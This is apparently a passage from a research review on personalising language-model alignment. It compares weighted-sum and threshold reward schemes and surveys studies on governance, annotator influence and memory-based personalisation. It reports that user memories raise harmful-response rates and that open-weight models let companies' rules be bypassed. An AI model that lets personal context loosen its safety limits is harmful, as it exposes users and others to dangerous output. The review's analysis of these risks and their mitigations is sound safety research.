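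Some of these risks did not appear in a short trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some models used memories of earlier conversations, others used a survey about the person, and the rest had no personal information. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the model or more likely to accept impossible suggestions. However, people who used the model with memories accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often, and their rate of sharing personal information rose faster. The trial was too short to rule out dependence that develops over months.

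To limit the risks, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three levels of control, in which no level can override the one above it. The law prohibits some content, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own rules, so one might allow a model with far-left or far-right views and another only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style.

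The paper also sketches how political philosophers might justify such limits. Mill's harm principle would allow any personalisation that harms nobody else, while Sandel and Habermas would ask whether it serves the common good. Mill's principle might permit a model that only confirms its user's political views, as a private choice, but Sandel and Habermas could object that it weakens public debate.

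Their proposal gives less protection to accuracy than Gârbacea's does. False statements are often legal, so a company could let users personalise a model towards a false belief. An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges that it has no principle for deciding which legal content belongs at which level. It also assumes that companies will act in good faith or face regulation. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can avoid the companies' rules by personalising a model with publicly available weights.

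### Whose judgements count as general

The 2023 paper also criticises the "tyranny of the crowdworker", the influence of a few paid annotators on models that millions of people use. Five contractors supplied half of the WebGPT comparisons, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Cheng and colleagues used both datasets to measure general preference ability in their three-stage experiment. A lower score on these datasets may therefore partly reflect disagreement with a small group of annotators.

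Fixing a judgement for everyone can be hard to justify. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) asks who may legitimately choose the standards when not everyone can take part. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that calling a rule a safety rule can hide the values behind it, which often rest on the assumption that all cultures agree about harm. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that developers often take safety standards from existing datasets without checking that they suit a new population.

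*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) goes further, calling safety itself "not universal but pluralistic". But its benchmark uses language models as raters, so it gives only indirect evidence of how people disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that training that kept annotators' disagreements reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority's choice, so including more views need not make a model less safe.

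Gârbacea replies that societies make binding laws despite disagreeing about values. Bounds could gain legitimacy the same way, through open deliberation and a process for challenging them. This describes a fair procedure, but it doesn't determine who takes part when a model has users in many countries.

A technical alternative is to hold fixed only the judgements on which everyone agrees. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns shared safety limits by looking for behaviour that people with different preferences all consistently reject. It assumes that the penalty for unsafe behaviour outweighs any personal taste, and it is formulated for actions in particular states rather than personalised chat.

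Fixing only the judgements that everyone shares would leave few fixed in datasets with as much disagreement as those Dong and colleagues used. It would also let a single person who wanted dangerous advice remove a safety limit for everyone. Requiring agreement from 95% of people would prevent this, though somebody would still have to choose the percentage and the people.

Personalisation doesn't remove the influence of a model's original values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), adapting a model to people's values improved its fit across the whole range of values, but it still fit some less well than others.

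### A weighted sum compared with a threshold

Developers can combine general and personal judgements in different ways. Suppose a general reward model and a personal one each score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | General score | Personal score | Weighted sum | General score at least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.78 | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.84 | No |

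C has the highest weighted sum when the general score is weighted 0.2 and the personal score 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 on the general score removes C, and B is then chosen over A because its personal score is higher.

A weighted sum would also pick B if the personal weight were between 0.29 and 0.71. But no fixed weight between 0 and 1 guarantees a minimum level of general quality. With equal weights, B scores 0.75, and C would overtake it if C's personal score rose to 1.4. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit, so a strong enough personal preference can outweigh any general objection. Factorised rewards such as the one Cai and colleagues use are also weighted sums, so they have the same weakness.

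The general score used for the threshold must come from a separate general model that personal training has not changed. If it came from the personalised model, the kind of damage that causes the personalisation tax might raise C's score from 0.2 to 0.6, and C would then pass the threshold and win. With low-rank adaptation, a developer can get the general score by switching off the personal addition.

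Even an unchanged general model makes mistakes, so the threshold will sometimes pass or reject the wrong responses. Suppose the model wrongly passes 5% of harmful responses, and its mistakes are independent. If the policy writes 20 harmful candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The personal score may then select it.

A threshold can also make the general model's biases impossible for a user to overcome. If the model scores a good answer in an unfamiliar dialect at 0.4, below the threshold, no personal score can bring that answer back, whereas a strong personal preference could with a weighted sum. The threshold therefore offers better protection than a weighted sum when the general model is right, but does more harm when it is wrong.

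A fixed threshold also works only if scores mean the same thing for every prompt, but Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. Adding 2 to all three general scores would leave the predicted preferences unchanged but let C pass. A developer could instead require a general score within 0.3 of the best candidate's, which excludes C no matter how much is added to all three. This rule fails when every candidate is bad, so the candidates should include a safe fallback, such as a refusal.

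*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which applies thresholds while the language model writes. For each likely next token, it estimates the scores the finished answer would receive, and it gives harmlessness more weight when the expected harmlessness score is too low. GPT-4 compared answers from SITAlign and from a leading weighted-sum method with alternative answers. It judged SITAlign's answers at least as helpful as the alternative more often than the other method's, by a margin of 22.3%, and SITAlign also met the harmlessness threshold.

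To show how a developer might choose that threshold, the researchers scored answers with an existing reward model and used GPT-4 to label which were harmless. On a scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 labelled just over 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 as harmless. Nearly a tenth of the answers above such a threshold could therefore be harmful, and any bias in GPT-4's labels would affect the developer's choice of threshold. SITAlign also applies the threshold to the expected score, so individual answers can still fall below it. The tests covered general qualities such as helpfulness and humour, not the preferences of individual users.

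A threshold gives no credit for general quality above the minimum. A response with a general score of 0.51 and a personal score of 0.81 would beat B, although B is much better by general standards. *Positive Alignment* similarly criticises safety rules for defining what a model must not do without describing a good answer. Developers could give credit for general quality above the minimum by using a weighted sum to choose among the responses that pass the threshold.

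### Safety can fall without any change of weights

A language model that reads personal information while it writes can become less safe even if the general reward model is protected. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models with and without memories of a user's earlier, harmless conversations. Across five memory systems, the memories raised the average rate of harmful responses by 15.8% to 243.7%, relative to the same model without them. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%.

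The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. Guo and colleagues think the personal context makes a harmful request seem innocent. In one model, they found that memories moved the internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. The effect varied with the memory system and was stronger when the memories were about a subject related to the request.

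Reminding the model not to let personal information justify a harmful request largely restored safety. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell below its level without memories in two of three systems and came close to it in the third. The third system also became clearly worse at using its memories to answer ordinary questions. The tests covered only single requests and included some synthetic conversations, so rates in everyday use may differ.

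A general threshold could catch some of these harmful responses. The general model should score them without the memories, which might otherwise distort its scores in the same way. But personal information is sometimes needed to recognise a danger, such as a recipe ingredient the user is allergic to. A developer could require each response to pass the threshold both with and without the memories, so that personal information could make the limits stricter but not looser.
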